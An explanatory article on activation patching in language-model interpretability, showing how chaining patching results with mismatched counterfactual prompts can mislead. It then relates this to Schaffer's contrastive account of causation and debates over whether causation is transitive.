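# Contrast mismatch when chaining activation-patching results

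## What an activation-patching result says

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, and is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis.

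*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of analysis to language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version of it to look for where a model recalls facts. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour.

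Researchers build a circuit by combining results from different experiments. If one experiment shows that component A affects component B, and another shows that B affects the output, they conclude that A affects the output through B. Each experiment compares two internal values and two outputs. If the experiments make different comparisons, there is a contrast mismatch, and the conclusion can be wrong.

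### Layers, heads and logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has twelve layers.

Each layer contains several attention heads (twelve in GPT-2 small) and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, and copies over a transformed mixture of the information there. The MLP works on each position separately. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

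The residual stream is the running total at each token position. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so later components work on the sum of what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them.

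An activation is the value a component takes during a run. A site is the part of the network that a researcher patches, such as the output of one attention head at one token position.

### One experiment, step by step

In a much-studied example from *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the person who isn't the giver. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

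To explain this behaviour by patching, the researcher needs a second prompt. The sentence above is the clean prompt, whose output needs explaining. The counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, supplies the replacement activations. It could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) construct their pairs by swapping one name in the second clause. They recommend this over adding random noise because the altered prompt is still an ordinary sentence of the same type, whereas noise may put the model into states that it never reaches on real text. Swapping a name also keeps the prompts the same length, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

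Take a head in one of the later layers, call it B, and let the site be B's output at the last token, "to". The experiment has three runs:

1. Clean run. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save B's output at the last token, and record the logits for "Mary" and "John".
2. Counterfactual run. Do the same with the counterfactual prompt.
3. Patched run. Run the model again on one of the two prompts. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite B's output with the value saved from the other prompt. Everything after that point proceeds as usual, and the later layers respond to the substituted value.

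The researcher then compares the logits of the patched run with those of the unpatched run on the same prompt. In a full study, the researcher repeats the patched run for every head, or for every layer and position, and averages the results over many prompt pairs.

The choice of prompts limits what this experiment can find. The two sentences are identical up to the comma, and activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. The activations in "When Mary and John went to the store," are therefore the same in both runs, so patching any of them has exactly zero effect. Yet Wang and colleagues found that certain heads at the last token, which they call name movers, copy the answer from the position where "Mary" first appears, so the model depends on that position even though this pair of prompts can't show it.

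Activation patching can be done in two directions. Noising patches counterfactual values into the clean run, and denoising patches clean values into the counterfactual run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes noising as a test of whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it.

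Noising and denoising the same head can give different results. If the right answer appears only when two heads both have their clean values, noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one restores nothing because the other still has its counterfactual value. If one of the two heads is enough, denoising either restores the behaviour, while noising just one leaves it intact. The second arrangement occurs at least partly in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying the name when the researcher disables the regular name movers.

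### The logit difference and the normalised score

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, the raw score for one token minus the raw score for another:

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means that the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name. The two names and their order stay the same in all runs, so the counterfactual run normally has a negative value. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) follows this convention, taking the names from the clean prompt and using them to score both prompts in the pair.

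The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that raises the logits of names in general. Logits also suit the way a transformer adds its components' outputs together. A component that adds 2 to a logit makes a similar contribution whatever the other logits are, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same addition can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. However, the logit difference can rise either because the logit for "Mary" rises or because the logit for "John" falls, so a patch that only damages the counterfactual run and lowers the logit of its favoured answer can look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

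Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, and researchers usually rescale them. Zhang and Nanda, following Wang and colleagues, divide the change that the patch makes by the whole gap between the clean and counterfactual runs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

The score is 0 when the patched run is at the counterfactual level and 1 when it is at the clean level. The following invented figures show the arithmetic for head B.

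| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.0 | +4.0 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | 12.5 | 15.5 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Denoising: counterfactual prompt, B at its clean value | 13.2 | 14.8 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Noising: clean prompt, B at its counterfactual value | 14.6 | 13.4 | +1.2 | 0.6 |

The gap between the first two runs is 4.0 − (−3.0) = 7.0. Denoising B raises the logit difference from −3.0 to −1.6, which restores 1.4 / 7.0 = 0.2 of the gap, and "John" still has the higher logit. Noising B lowers the logit difference from +4.0 to +1.2, which removes 2.8 / 7.0 = 0.4 of the gap and leaves 0.6, and "Mary" still has the higher logit.

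So the same head, with the same two values, accounts for 0.2 of the gap in one direction and 0.4 in the other. If B's output went straight to the logits and nothing downstream responded to it, the two shifts would be about equal. They differ because the rest of the network processes B's output together with clean values in one case and counterfactual values in the other.

Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the correct name's logit. Restoring the clean output of such a head can reduce the logit difference and give a negative score. The score also depends on each prompt pair's gap. A change of 1.4 logits gives a score of 0.2 when the gap is 7.0 but 0.4 when it is 3.5, so equal scores from different pairs need not mean equal effects. The same calculation works for other measures. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion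 Language Models* (2026) applies it to the probability of the correct answer and reports the result as a percentage.

### A claim with four places

The denoising result in the table supports the claim that the clean value of B's output at the last token, rather than the counterfactual value, makes the model favour "Mary" rather than "John". This claim has four terms, two for the values of B's output and two for the model's outputs.

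| Place | In the example |
|---|---|
| Value of the site | B's output on the clean prompt |
| Value it replaces | B's output on the counterfactual prompt |
| Output | Mary |
| Alternative output (the foil) | John |

"Favour" here is a matter of degree, since the patch moved the scores towards "Mary" by 1.4 logits but did not give "Mary" the highest score. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer gives causal claims in general this four-place form. A patching experiment fills all four places even if the researcher doesn't write them down, because running it requires choosing a replacement value and a measure of the output. A careful report also states the set of prompts the researcher averaged over and the direction of the patch, which fixes the state of the rest of the network.

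People often shorten such a result to "this head causes the answer Mary". The short version names only the head and the answer, and omits two things that matter: the activation the head's output was compared with, and the answer Mary was compared with.

Whether patching B has an effect can depend on which counterfactual prompt supplies the new value. In the example, the counterfactual prompt changes both the answer's name and its position, from "Mary", the first name in the sentence, to "John", the second. Heimersheim and Nanda list alternative prompts for this task and the property that each one isolates. One of them, adapted to this example, is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer changes to "John" but is still the first name in the sentence. Suppose that B's output carries only the answer's position, not the name. With the original pair of prompts, B's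 value changes and the patch has an effect. With the new pair, B has the same value in both runs, so the patch has no effect. "B causes the answer Mary" would appear true after the first experiment and false after the second, although the two four-place claims are compatible.

Wang and colleagues used a different counterfactual, replacing the original two names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appears twice and the sentence has no single right answer. This removes the duplication, which the Mary and John pair leaves in place. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of counterfactual, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

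An activation-patching result leaves out whatever the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It misses components that encode that the answer should be a country, even though the model needs them to answer correctly.

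The foil disappears too. A head that raises "Mary" and "John" by the same amount has no effect on the difference between them, but it may have a large effect on whether the model produces "Mary" rather than "the". Some versions of the method have no clear foil. Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject, and Zhang and Nanda note that a prompt corrupted this way has no definite answer of its own to compare with the correct one.

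The word "causes" also suggests more than the experiment established, even when the contrasts are stated. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that patching head 9.6 on sentences of the Mary and John type supports the claim that intervening on the head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the head is the mechanism, since other routes may exist, or that the finding holds for all similar prompts. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study that inferred the strength of a claim largely from its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings. They address the strength of causal claims, which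 can be right even when the contrasts are missing.

The negative shorthand, "this head does not matter", is no more reliable. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts, using the same kind of name exchange and measuring the logit difference. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With this threshold, they detected one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified.

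### Joining two results

The shorthand may do little harm for a single experiment, because a reader can look up the prompts. It causes problems when a researcher combines two shortened results.

Circuit research commonly studies links between heads. In the multi-stage circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, some heads change what the name movers attend to, and the name movers then write to the logits. To get evidence for a link between two heads, a researcher can patch the first and measure the activation of the second instead of the final output.

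Suppose a researcher suspects that an earlier head, A, contributes to the choice of "Mary" through head B. In the first experiment, the clean prompt is the usual one, and the counterfactual prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which swaps the names in the first clause but leaves "Mary" as the right answer. The researcher patches A's counterfactual value into the clean run and finds that B's output changes. In the second experiment, the counterfactual prompt is the one where Mary gives the drink. The researcher patches B's counterfactual value into the clean run, and the logit difference falls from +4.0 to +1.2. The researcher concludes that since A affects B and B affects the output, A affects the output through B.

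Both experimental results may be correct even though the conclusion is false. B's output is a vector with many components, so it could carry both the name that B copied and some information about the position it copied from. Patching A with the first pair of prompts may have changed the position information but not the name, while patching B with the second pair changed the name. If the later layers use the name but not the position, patching A leaves the logit difference at +4.0.

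*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers should expect dependence in neural networks to be non-transitive by default, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In the example, both links compare head B's clean output with an altered one, but the altered outputs differ. The first link uses the output B produces after the patch to A, and the second uses the output B produces on a different sentence. The researcher has not yet put the first altered output into the model and measured its effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

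## The contrastive account of causation and when causes chain

Suppose that one event, $c$, causes another, $d$, and that $d$ causes $e$. If $c$ always causes $e$ in such cases, causation is transitive, like "taller than". If $c$ only sometimes causes $e$, causation is more like "touching", since a chair can touch a table that touches a wall without touching the wall itself. *Causes of causes* (Broadbent, 2010) uses both relations to frame the question of whether causation is transitive.

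In many cases causation is transitive, like "taller than". If a player's strike causes the white ball to hit the red, and that hit causes the red to roll into the pocket, then the strike causes the red to go in. But philosophers have also collected cases in which each causal claim in the chain seems true and the conclusion seems false. Schaffer's four-place account of causal claims offers an explanation of these cases that keeps a form of transitivity.

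### Four places instead of two

On the traditional view, causation relates two events, a cause $c$ and an effect $e$. In a 2005 paper, *Contrastive Causation*, Schaffer argued that it relates four:

$$c \text{ rather than } c^* \text{ causes } e \text{ rather than } e^*$$

The events $c$ and $e$ happened, while $c^*$ and $e^*$ are alternatives that did not. *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo, 2015) gives Schaffer's truth condition for the claim that $c$ rather than $c^*$ caused $e$ rather than $e^*$. Roughly, the claim is true if $e^*$ would have occurred had $c^*$ occurred.

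Under an older test, whether $c$ was a cause depends on what would have happened if $c$ had not occurred. The test doesn't specify what would have replaced $c$, and the answer can depend on that. *Causal Contextualism* (Schaffer, 2013) gives the example of a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. Whether the setting caused this outcome depends on which alternative setting we compare it with.

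| Alternative setting | Alternative outcome | What that setting would have led to | Four-place claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Derailment | Derailment | True |
| Express | Derailment | Swift arrival | False |
| Express | Swift arrival | Swift arrival | True |
| Broken | Swift arrival | Derailment | False |

There was only one setting of the switch and only one arrival, so the rows differ only in what the claim compares them with.

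Other philosophers had already added an alternative on one side only, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists both forms. Bas van Fraassen put the alternative on the side of the effect, giving "$c$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$". The idea comes from why-questions. Someone who asks why John kissed Mary may want to know why he kissed her rather than shaking her hand, or why he kissed Mary rather than Suzy, and the two questions need different answers. Christopher Hitchcock, working on probabilistic causation, put the alternative on the side of the cause, giving "$c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$". Maslen (2004), and Northcott (2008) in *Causation and contrast classes*, developed accounts close to Schaffer's, and Maslen applied hers to transitivity.

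Schaffer's full formula allows a set of alternatives to the cause, written $C^*$, and a set of alternatives to the effect, written $E^*$. Sets create a difficulty when their members would lead to different results. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, describe guinea pigs whose colour depends on one pair of genes. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and animals with bb are white. Suppose we ask whether an animal's having BB rather than Bb or bb caused it to be black rather than white. With bb it would have been white, but with Bb it would still have been black.

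Northcott holds that causation is not well defined in a case like this. The alternatives must be uniform, meaning either all members of $C^*$ lead to members of $E^*$ or none do. The question about a white animal with bb meets this requirement, because both other combinations would have made it black.

Schaffer also requires that each alternative effect would have been produced by some alternative cause. Northcott thinks this is unnecessary. Suppose a newly appointed defence minister obtains a budget of one billion dollars, and every other candidate would have obtained less. The appointment still caused the higher budget, even if there is some smaller budget that none of the other candidates would have obtained.

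### Fixing the middle contrast

The four-place form makes it possible to restate transitivity. Schaffer calls the new principle differential transitivity. It has two premises:

1. $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $d$ rather than $d^*$.
2. $d$ rather than $d^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$.

If both premises are true, it follows that $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. The middle contrast, $d$ rather than $d^*$, has to be the same in both premises. Schaffer claims that in apparent counterexamples to transitivity, $d^*$ differs between the two premises.

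The best-known example comes from Michael McDermott (1995). A terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off. He presses the button with his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left forefinger, and pressing with his left forefinger caused the explosion, but it seems wrong to say that the bite caused the explosion.

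Structural equations make the comparison exact. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of the variables that directly influence it. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken another value, we replace its equation with that value and recalculate everything that depends on it. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) uses this method to argue that causation is not transitive.

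Let $B$ be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let $P$ be the way the terrorist presses the button, with the values right, left and none. Let $E$ be 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$P = \begin{cases} \text{left} & \text{if } B = 1 \\ \text{right} & \text{if } B = 0 \end{cases} \qquad E = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P = \text{left or right} \\ 0 & \text{if } P = \text{none} \end{cases}$$

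In the actual case, $B = 1$, $P = \text{left}$ and $E = 1$. Setting $B$ to 0 changes $P$ to right, which supports the claim about the bite and the left-handed press. Setting $P$ to none changes $E$ to 0, which supports the claim about the press and the explosion. But setting $B$ to 0 and working through both equations gives $P = \text{right}$ and $E = 1$, so the bomb still explodes.

One calculation compared a left-handed press with a right-handed press, and the other compared it with no press. If both use the same alternative, one of the links is false.

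| Middle contrast | Bite to press | Press to explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Left rather than right | True | False, because a right-handed press also detonates the bomb |
| Left rather than none | False, because without the bite he presses with his right finger | True |

Differential transitivity therefore has no false conclusion to answer for here. It would need both entries in one row to be true.

Schaffer also describes a variant in which the chain holds. In this variant, the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head, so $B$ has a third value, which leads to $P = \text{none}$. Biting off the finger rather than the head caused a left-handed press rather than none, and a left-handed press rather than none caused the explosion. It follows that biting off the finger rather than the head caused the explosion, which is true because the terrorist could not have pressed the button without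 his head.

A simpler way to deal with McDermott's case might be to say that the press caused the explosion and that it doesn't matter which hand he used. If $P$ had only the values "press" and "no press", the bite would have made no difference to $P$, and there would be no chain to explain. In Laurie Paul's more refined version, causation relates aspects of events. The bite caused the press to be left-handed, but the explosion did not depend on that aspect. Ned Hall objected with a case in which the terrorist, having lost his finger, orders an underling to press the button. An order and a press are hard to describe as one event with different aspects, but the contrastive account doesn't need them to be one event. The alternative to giving the order is pressing the button himself in the link from the bite to the order, and doing neither in the link from the order to the explosion. The middle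 contrast therefore shifts as before.

### The boulder case

Hitchcock is also the source of a case that does not fit this diagnosis, and Mueller draws on it in an argument about neural networks. A boulder bounces towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes him to duck, and ducking causes him to survive, but the boulder does not cause him to survive.

Two values are enough for each variable here. Let $F = 1$ if the boulder falls, $D = 1$ if the hiker ducks, and $L = 1$ if he lives. He ducks only if the boulder falls, and he dies only if it falls and he doesn't duck:

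$$D = F \qquad L = \max(1 - F,\ D)$$

| Boulder falls ($F$) | Hiker ducks ($D$) | Hiker lives ($L$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the actual case. If the boulder had not fallen, the hiker would not have ducked, so the boulder's falling rather than not falling caused him to duck rather than stay upright. If he had stayed upright while the boulder fell, he would have died, so ducking rather than staying upright caused him to live rather than die. Both claims use the same middle contrast, ducking rather than staying upright, and both pass Schaffer's test. Differential transitivity then implies that the boulder's falling rather than not falling caused him to live rather than die. But this conclusion fails the test, because he would also have lived if the boulder had not fallen.

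A general version shows where the gap is. Let the cause, the middle event and the effect be variables $X$, $M$ and $Y$, with $M = f(X)$ and $Y = g(X, M)$. The function $g$ takes $X$ as an input because the cause may also influence the effect directly. Schaffer's test then requires the following:

- for the link from cause to middle event, $f(c^*) = d^*$;
- for the link from middle event to effect, $g(c, d^*) = e^*$;
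- for the conclusion, $g(c^*, d^*) = e^*$.

The link from the middle event to the effect describes what happens when $M$ changes while $X$ keeps its actual value, $c$, but the conclusion describes what happens when both change. In the boulder case, $g(1, 0) = 0$ but $g(0, 0) = 1$, because staying upright is fatal only when the boulder is falling.

The gap arises because conditionals of this kind are not transitive, as is well known. "If A had happened, B would have happened" and "if B had happened, C would have happened" do not together imply "if A had happened, C would have happened". Replacing the second premise with "if A and B had both happened, C would have happened" makes the inference valid. Differential transitivity, read with Schaffer's test, therefore needs the further premise that $d^*$ leads to $e^*$ when $c^*$ has also occurred.

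McDermott's case satisfies the further premise automatically because the bite influences the explosion only through the press. In the boulder case, the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. A direct influence is not a problem if it doesn't change the outcome once the middle event has its alternative value. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has stated more general conditions under which causation is transitive.

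According to Montminy and Russo, Schaffer's general answer is that differential transitivity has no counterexamples and that supposed ones involve a shift in $d^*$. This answer can be applied to the boulder case if we describe the hiker's behaviour more finely. Without the boulder, he would have stayed upright on a clear path, whereas the alternative that would have killed him is staying upright in the path of a boulder. On this description, the middle contrast does shift.

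But the middle variable now includes whether the boulder fell, so it overlaps with the cause, while counterfactual theories of causation require cause and effect to be distinct events. The same move would also save differential transitivity from any counterexample. Any relevant difference in the surroundings could become part of the middle event, so the principle would not help us judge real chains.

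It is more plausible to keep the counterfactual test and accept that a fixed middle contrast is not sufficient for causes to chain than to keep the chaining principle and drop the test. A defender of the principle could point out that Schaffer offers the test only as a rough condition and, as Broadbent notes, doubts whether a non-circular analysis of causation is possible. The defender could then insist that the boulder's falling did cause the hiker to live rather than die. But this is hard to accept on a theory about difference-making, because the hiker would have lived either way. Schaffer himself rejects the claim that setting the switch to "local" rather than "express" caused the passengers to arrive, because they would have arrived either way.

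### Why causal relations seem to add up

If causation isn't transitive, then the many chains that do hold need an explanation. Broadbent considers this the strongest argument for transitivity. Suppose Able throws a rock, the rock hits a bottle, and the bottle smashes. The throw caused the smash by causing the impact, and if the rock had missed, we would not say that the throw caused the smash. Whether the throw caused the smash therefore depends on the links between them. Touching is different, because whether a chair touches a wall has nothing to do with whether each of them touches a table.

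Broadbent objects that earlier non-transitive theories classify the cases without explaining this dependence. A theory could require, for example, that $c$ also raise the chance of $e$. That condition might classify every chain correctly, but it would treat the relation between $c$ and $e$ as a separate fact that sometimes happens to hold when the links do.

Broadbent's own proposal is that $c$ causes $e$ only if $c$ would not have occurred had $e$ not occurred. He argues that this condition follows from the links in exactly those chains where causation is transitive. The boulder case fails the condition, since the hiker's death would not mean that the boulder had stayed where it was. The dog bite case also fails, since a bomb that didn't explode would not mean that the dog hadn't bitten. However, the condition requires reasoning backwards in time, which David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals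 rules out. Broadbent acknowledges this and argues that there are independent reasons to allow such reasoning, including that Lewis's own account of contrastive explanation seems to need it.

The contrastive account suggests an explanation that doesn't reason backwards. When the middle contrast is fixed and the further premise holds, the links entail the overall relation, because $g(c^*, d^*) = e^*$ and $f(c^*) = d^*$ together guarantee it. The boulder case breaks the further premise, so the links there don't guarantee the overall relation. This answers Broadbent's question about how a non-transitive relation can hold across a chain on some occasions and not on others.

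However, it doesn't cover every chain that people accept. Suppose that Baker is standing by and will throw, and hit the bottle, if and only if Able doesn't throw. Able throws and smashes the bottle. Let $A = 1$ if Able throws, $H = 1$ if his rock hits, and $S = 1$ if the bottle smashes. Since Baker throws exactly when $A = 0$, the equations are

$$H = A \qquad S = \max(1 - A,\ H)$$

This case has the same equations as the boulder case, apart from the variable names. Able's throw caused the impact, the impact caused the smash, and the bottle would have smashed even without Able's throw. So under the four-place test, Able's throwing rather than not throwing did not cause the bottle to smash rather than stay whole. Yet almost everyone thinks Able's throw caused the smash, although they think the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival.

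Lewis's early theory counted any chain of dependence as causation. This gives the expected answer for Able but an unwelcome one for the boulder. Hitchcock's later method separates the two cases by looking at one route at a time. If the model includes Baker's behaviour as a separate variable, we can hold it at its actual value, not throwing, and the smash then depends on Able's throw. Broadbent points out that the boulder case has no variable off the route to hold fixed. The method works, but its verdict depends on which variables the model includes.

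The equations determine whether a difference in the cause would make a difference to the effect, and they do so in the same way for Able and for the boulder. Whether to call the event a cause depends on more than that, so the two questions are partly separate.

### Counterexamples from grounding

Another challenge comes from grounding, the non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. For example, a ball is coloured because it is red, but its redness doesn't cause it to be coloured. Schaffer argues that grounding, like causation, has four places and satisfies differential transitivity. *Difference-making grounds* (Krämer and Roski, 2017) presents a counterexample that keeps the middle contrast fixed.

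Take a ball that is red all over except for one tiny green spot. Call its exact distribution of colours $d$, and count a ball as largely red if at least 99% of its surface is red. Now imagine another distribution, $d'$, in which the spot is red but half of the ball's surface is green. Krämer and Roski propose two claims:

1. The spot's being green rather than red partly grounds the ball's having $d$ rather than $d'$.
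2. The ball's having $d$ rather than $d'$ grounds its being largely red rather than half green.

The reason given for claim 1 is that the spot's colour is part of the difference between $d$ and $d'$. By differential transitivity, the spot's being green rather than red would then partly ground the ball's being largely red rather than half green. That is absurd, since the green spot makes the ball less red.

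This example doesn't carry over to causation under Schaffer's counterfactual test. Suppose a painter painted the spot green. If the painter had used red instead, the ball would have been red all over, and would not have had distribution $d'$, with half its surface green. So the painter's choice of green rather than red did not cause the ball to have $d$ rather than $d'$, and the first link in the chain fails. Grounding is different because, as Krämer and Roski argue, it doesn't generally require counterfactual dependence. A fact can partly ground a difference by accounting for a portion of it. A theory of causation that allowed such partial contributions, without a counterfactual test for the whole contrast, would face the same problem as grounding.

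A Harvard seminar handout, *Is Grounding Transitive and Irreflexive?* (2013), argues against the principle in another way, using sets of alternatives. Let $S = \{a, b, c\}$. The fact that $c$ belongs to $S$, rather than not belonging to it, grounds the fact that $S$ has exactly three members rather than any other number. That fact grounds the fact that $S$ is finite rather than infinite. But $c$'s belonging to $S$ does not ground $S$'s being finite rather than infinite, since $S$ would also be finite without $c$.

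This one does have a causal counterpart in the dog-bite case. Let the alternatives to the left-handed press be the set {right, none} in both links. Without the bite, the terrorist would have pressed with his right finger, which is in the set. No press, which is also in the set, would have prevented the explosion. If one suitable member is enough for each link, both links are true with the same middle set, but the conclusion that the bite caused the explosion is still false. The first link uses "right" and the second uses "none".

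Northcott's uniformity requirement blocks the argument. The bomb would have exploded after a right-handed press but not without a press, so the link from the press to the explosion is not well defined for this set. Schaffer's additional requirement blocks the argument at the earlier link, because no alternative to the bite in the original story would have led to no press. The handout's example fails for the same reasons if one applies the causal requirements to it. Without $c$, $S$ would not have had most of its other possible sizes, and only some of those possible sizes are infinite.

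So the grounding cases show that wording the middle contrast the same way isn't enough when the contrast is a set, but they don't refute differential transitivity for causation. The chain holds if every member of $C^*$ leads to some member of the middle set and every member of the middle set leads to some member of $E^*$, again provided the further premise is true.

### Do the contrasts shift, or do the circumstances?

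Montminy and Russo reject the four-place account and defend causal invariantism, the view that the truth of "$c$ causes $e$" does not depend on the conversation in which someone says it. On their account the claim is true, roughly, if both events occurred and some relevant change to $c$ would have made $e$ significantly different. The complete absence of $c$ always counts as a relevant change, and so do intermediate changes, such as 9 milligrams of poison instead of 10. General human norms also help determine relevance, but the interests of particular speakers do not.

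They object that Schaffer changes the story in his treatment of the dog bite. Nothing in the original suggests that the dog might bite off the terrorist's head, but in the variant it was supposed to and presumably could have. If "the bite caused the explosion" is false of the original and true of the variant, that may be because the circumstances differ. On any theory, the truth of a causal claim can depend on what actually happened. To show that context matters, Schaffer would have to change the conversation while keeping the circumstances fixed.

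They make the same objection to one of Northcott's arguments. Captain shouts "Fire!", his assistant fires, and Victim, who heard the shout, ducks and survives. Northcott says the shout didn't cause Victim to survive if Victim was about to disappear into a crowd, but did if the assistant was waiting for a silent signal. These two versions differ in the situation itself rather than in the conversation about it.

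This criticism of the two pairs of stories is fair, but it is less effective against examples in which the alternatives vary within one story. Julian Reiss's talk slides, *Contrastive Causation* (2015), treat the shout this way. The shout made no difference to Victim's survival compared with no command, but it saved him compared with a silent command. The railway switch has the same form, since all three settings exist throughout.

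An invariantist can respond that "setting the switch to local caused the passengers to arrive" is true but unhelpful to say in some conversations. Schaffer gives three reasons to doubt this. First, a true but irrelevant remark sounds irrelevant, whereas the claim that "local" rather than "express" caused the arrival sounds false. Second, people are willing to assert the opposite. Forest rangers will say that oxygen did not cause a fire, but nobody denies that the earth is round because someone brought it up at the wrong moment. Third, adding "I don't mean that the lightning played no role" doesn't make the claim that oxygen caused the fire any more acceptable. Schaffer does not regard these arguments as decisive, and invariantists may find other explanations for what people say.

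Montminy and Russo also draw a different conclusion about transitivity. They regard the original dog-bite story as a genuine counterexample. They suggest that people expect causation to be transitive because they think of it as production, in which something such as energy passes from cause to effect. Production is transitive, but difference-making in general isn't. Schaffer worries that without transitivity nothing would connect the events in a causal history. Montminy and Russo reply that the bite is still part of the history of the explosion, even though it isn't a cause of it, because each event in the sequence caused the next.

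The disagreement matters less for chaining than it may seem. Both sides accept that without the bite he would have pressed with his right finger, and that without any press there would have been no explosion. On Montminy and Russo's account, each link is true because some relevant change makes a difference. But the change that makes the press a cause of the explosion is removing it altogether, and removing the bite would only change which finger he used. This is the shift that Schaffer describes, with the word "some" leaving the alternatives unstated.

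Leaving them hidden creates a problem. Montminy and Russo count an event happening in a slightly different way as a relevant change. If the boulder had bounced a little lower, it might have hit the hiker even though he ducked. Taken literally, their condition would then make the boulder a cause of his survival. They could answer that this change isn't relevant, or that the condition is only approximate, but a four-place claim avoids the problem by stating which change it is about.

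### Which alternatives may one choose?

Anyone who states the alternatives has to decide which ones to allow. In *Contrastive Causation*, Reiss imagines giving a talk after eating a full English breakfast. The breakfast didn't cause the talk. But poisoned porridge would have prevented the talk, so by the four-place test, eating the full English rather than the poisoned porridge caused him to give it. If the alternative is destructive enough, almost anything that leaves a person alive counts as a cause of what the person does next. Reiss calls this the problem of spurious preventers.

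He concludes that contrasts resolve puzzles about causation only with an account of which contrasts are admissible. He proposes that this depends on context, which includes the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people involved and the presuppositions and norms of whoever is analysing the case. He then argues that once the theory includes context, stating the contrasts is redundant.

One can accept the problem without accepting that last step. The explicit claim about the poisoned porridge is odd but true, because the porridge would have prevented the talk. Shortening it to "the breakfast caused the talk" is misleading, because that suggests an ordinary alternative such as toast or no breakfast. Similarly, in the head-biting dog example, the bite is a cause of the explosion, but only in comparison with an alternative that few people would think of. On this view, admissibility determines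 which true four-place claims are worth making, and in particular which one a speaker means by a two-place claim, but not whether two explicit claims chain.

Schaffer concedes that there is no obvious general way to recover the alternatives from what a speaker says, and Krämer and Roski note that he has no objective criteria for choosing them and doubts that any exist. Some fields do have a rule. For law, Schaffer has proposed that the alternative to the defendant's act is lawful conduct, and the alternative to the harm is a better outcome for the plaintiff. Weber and De Bal illustrate this with a lifeguard who was napping when a boy drowned. A court should compare the nap with paying attention, not with leaving to smoke a cigarette, because leaving the pool would also have been a breach of duty.

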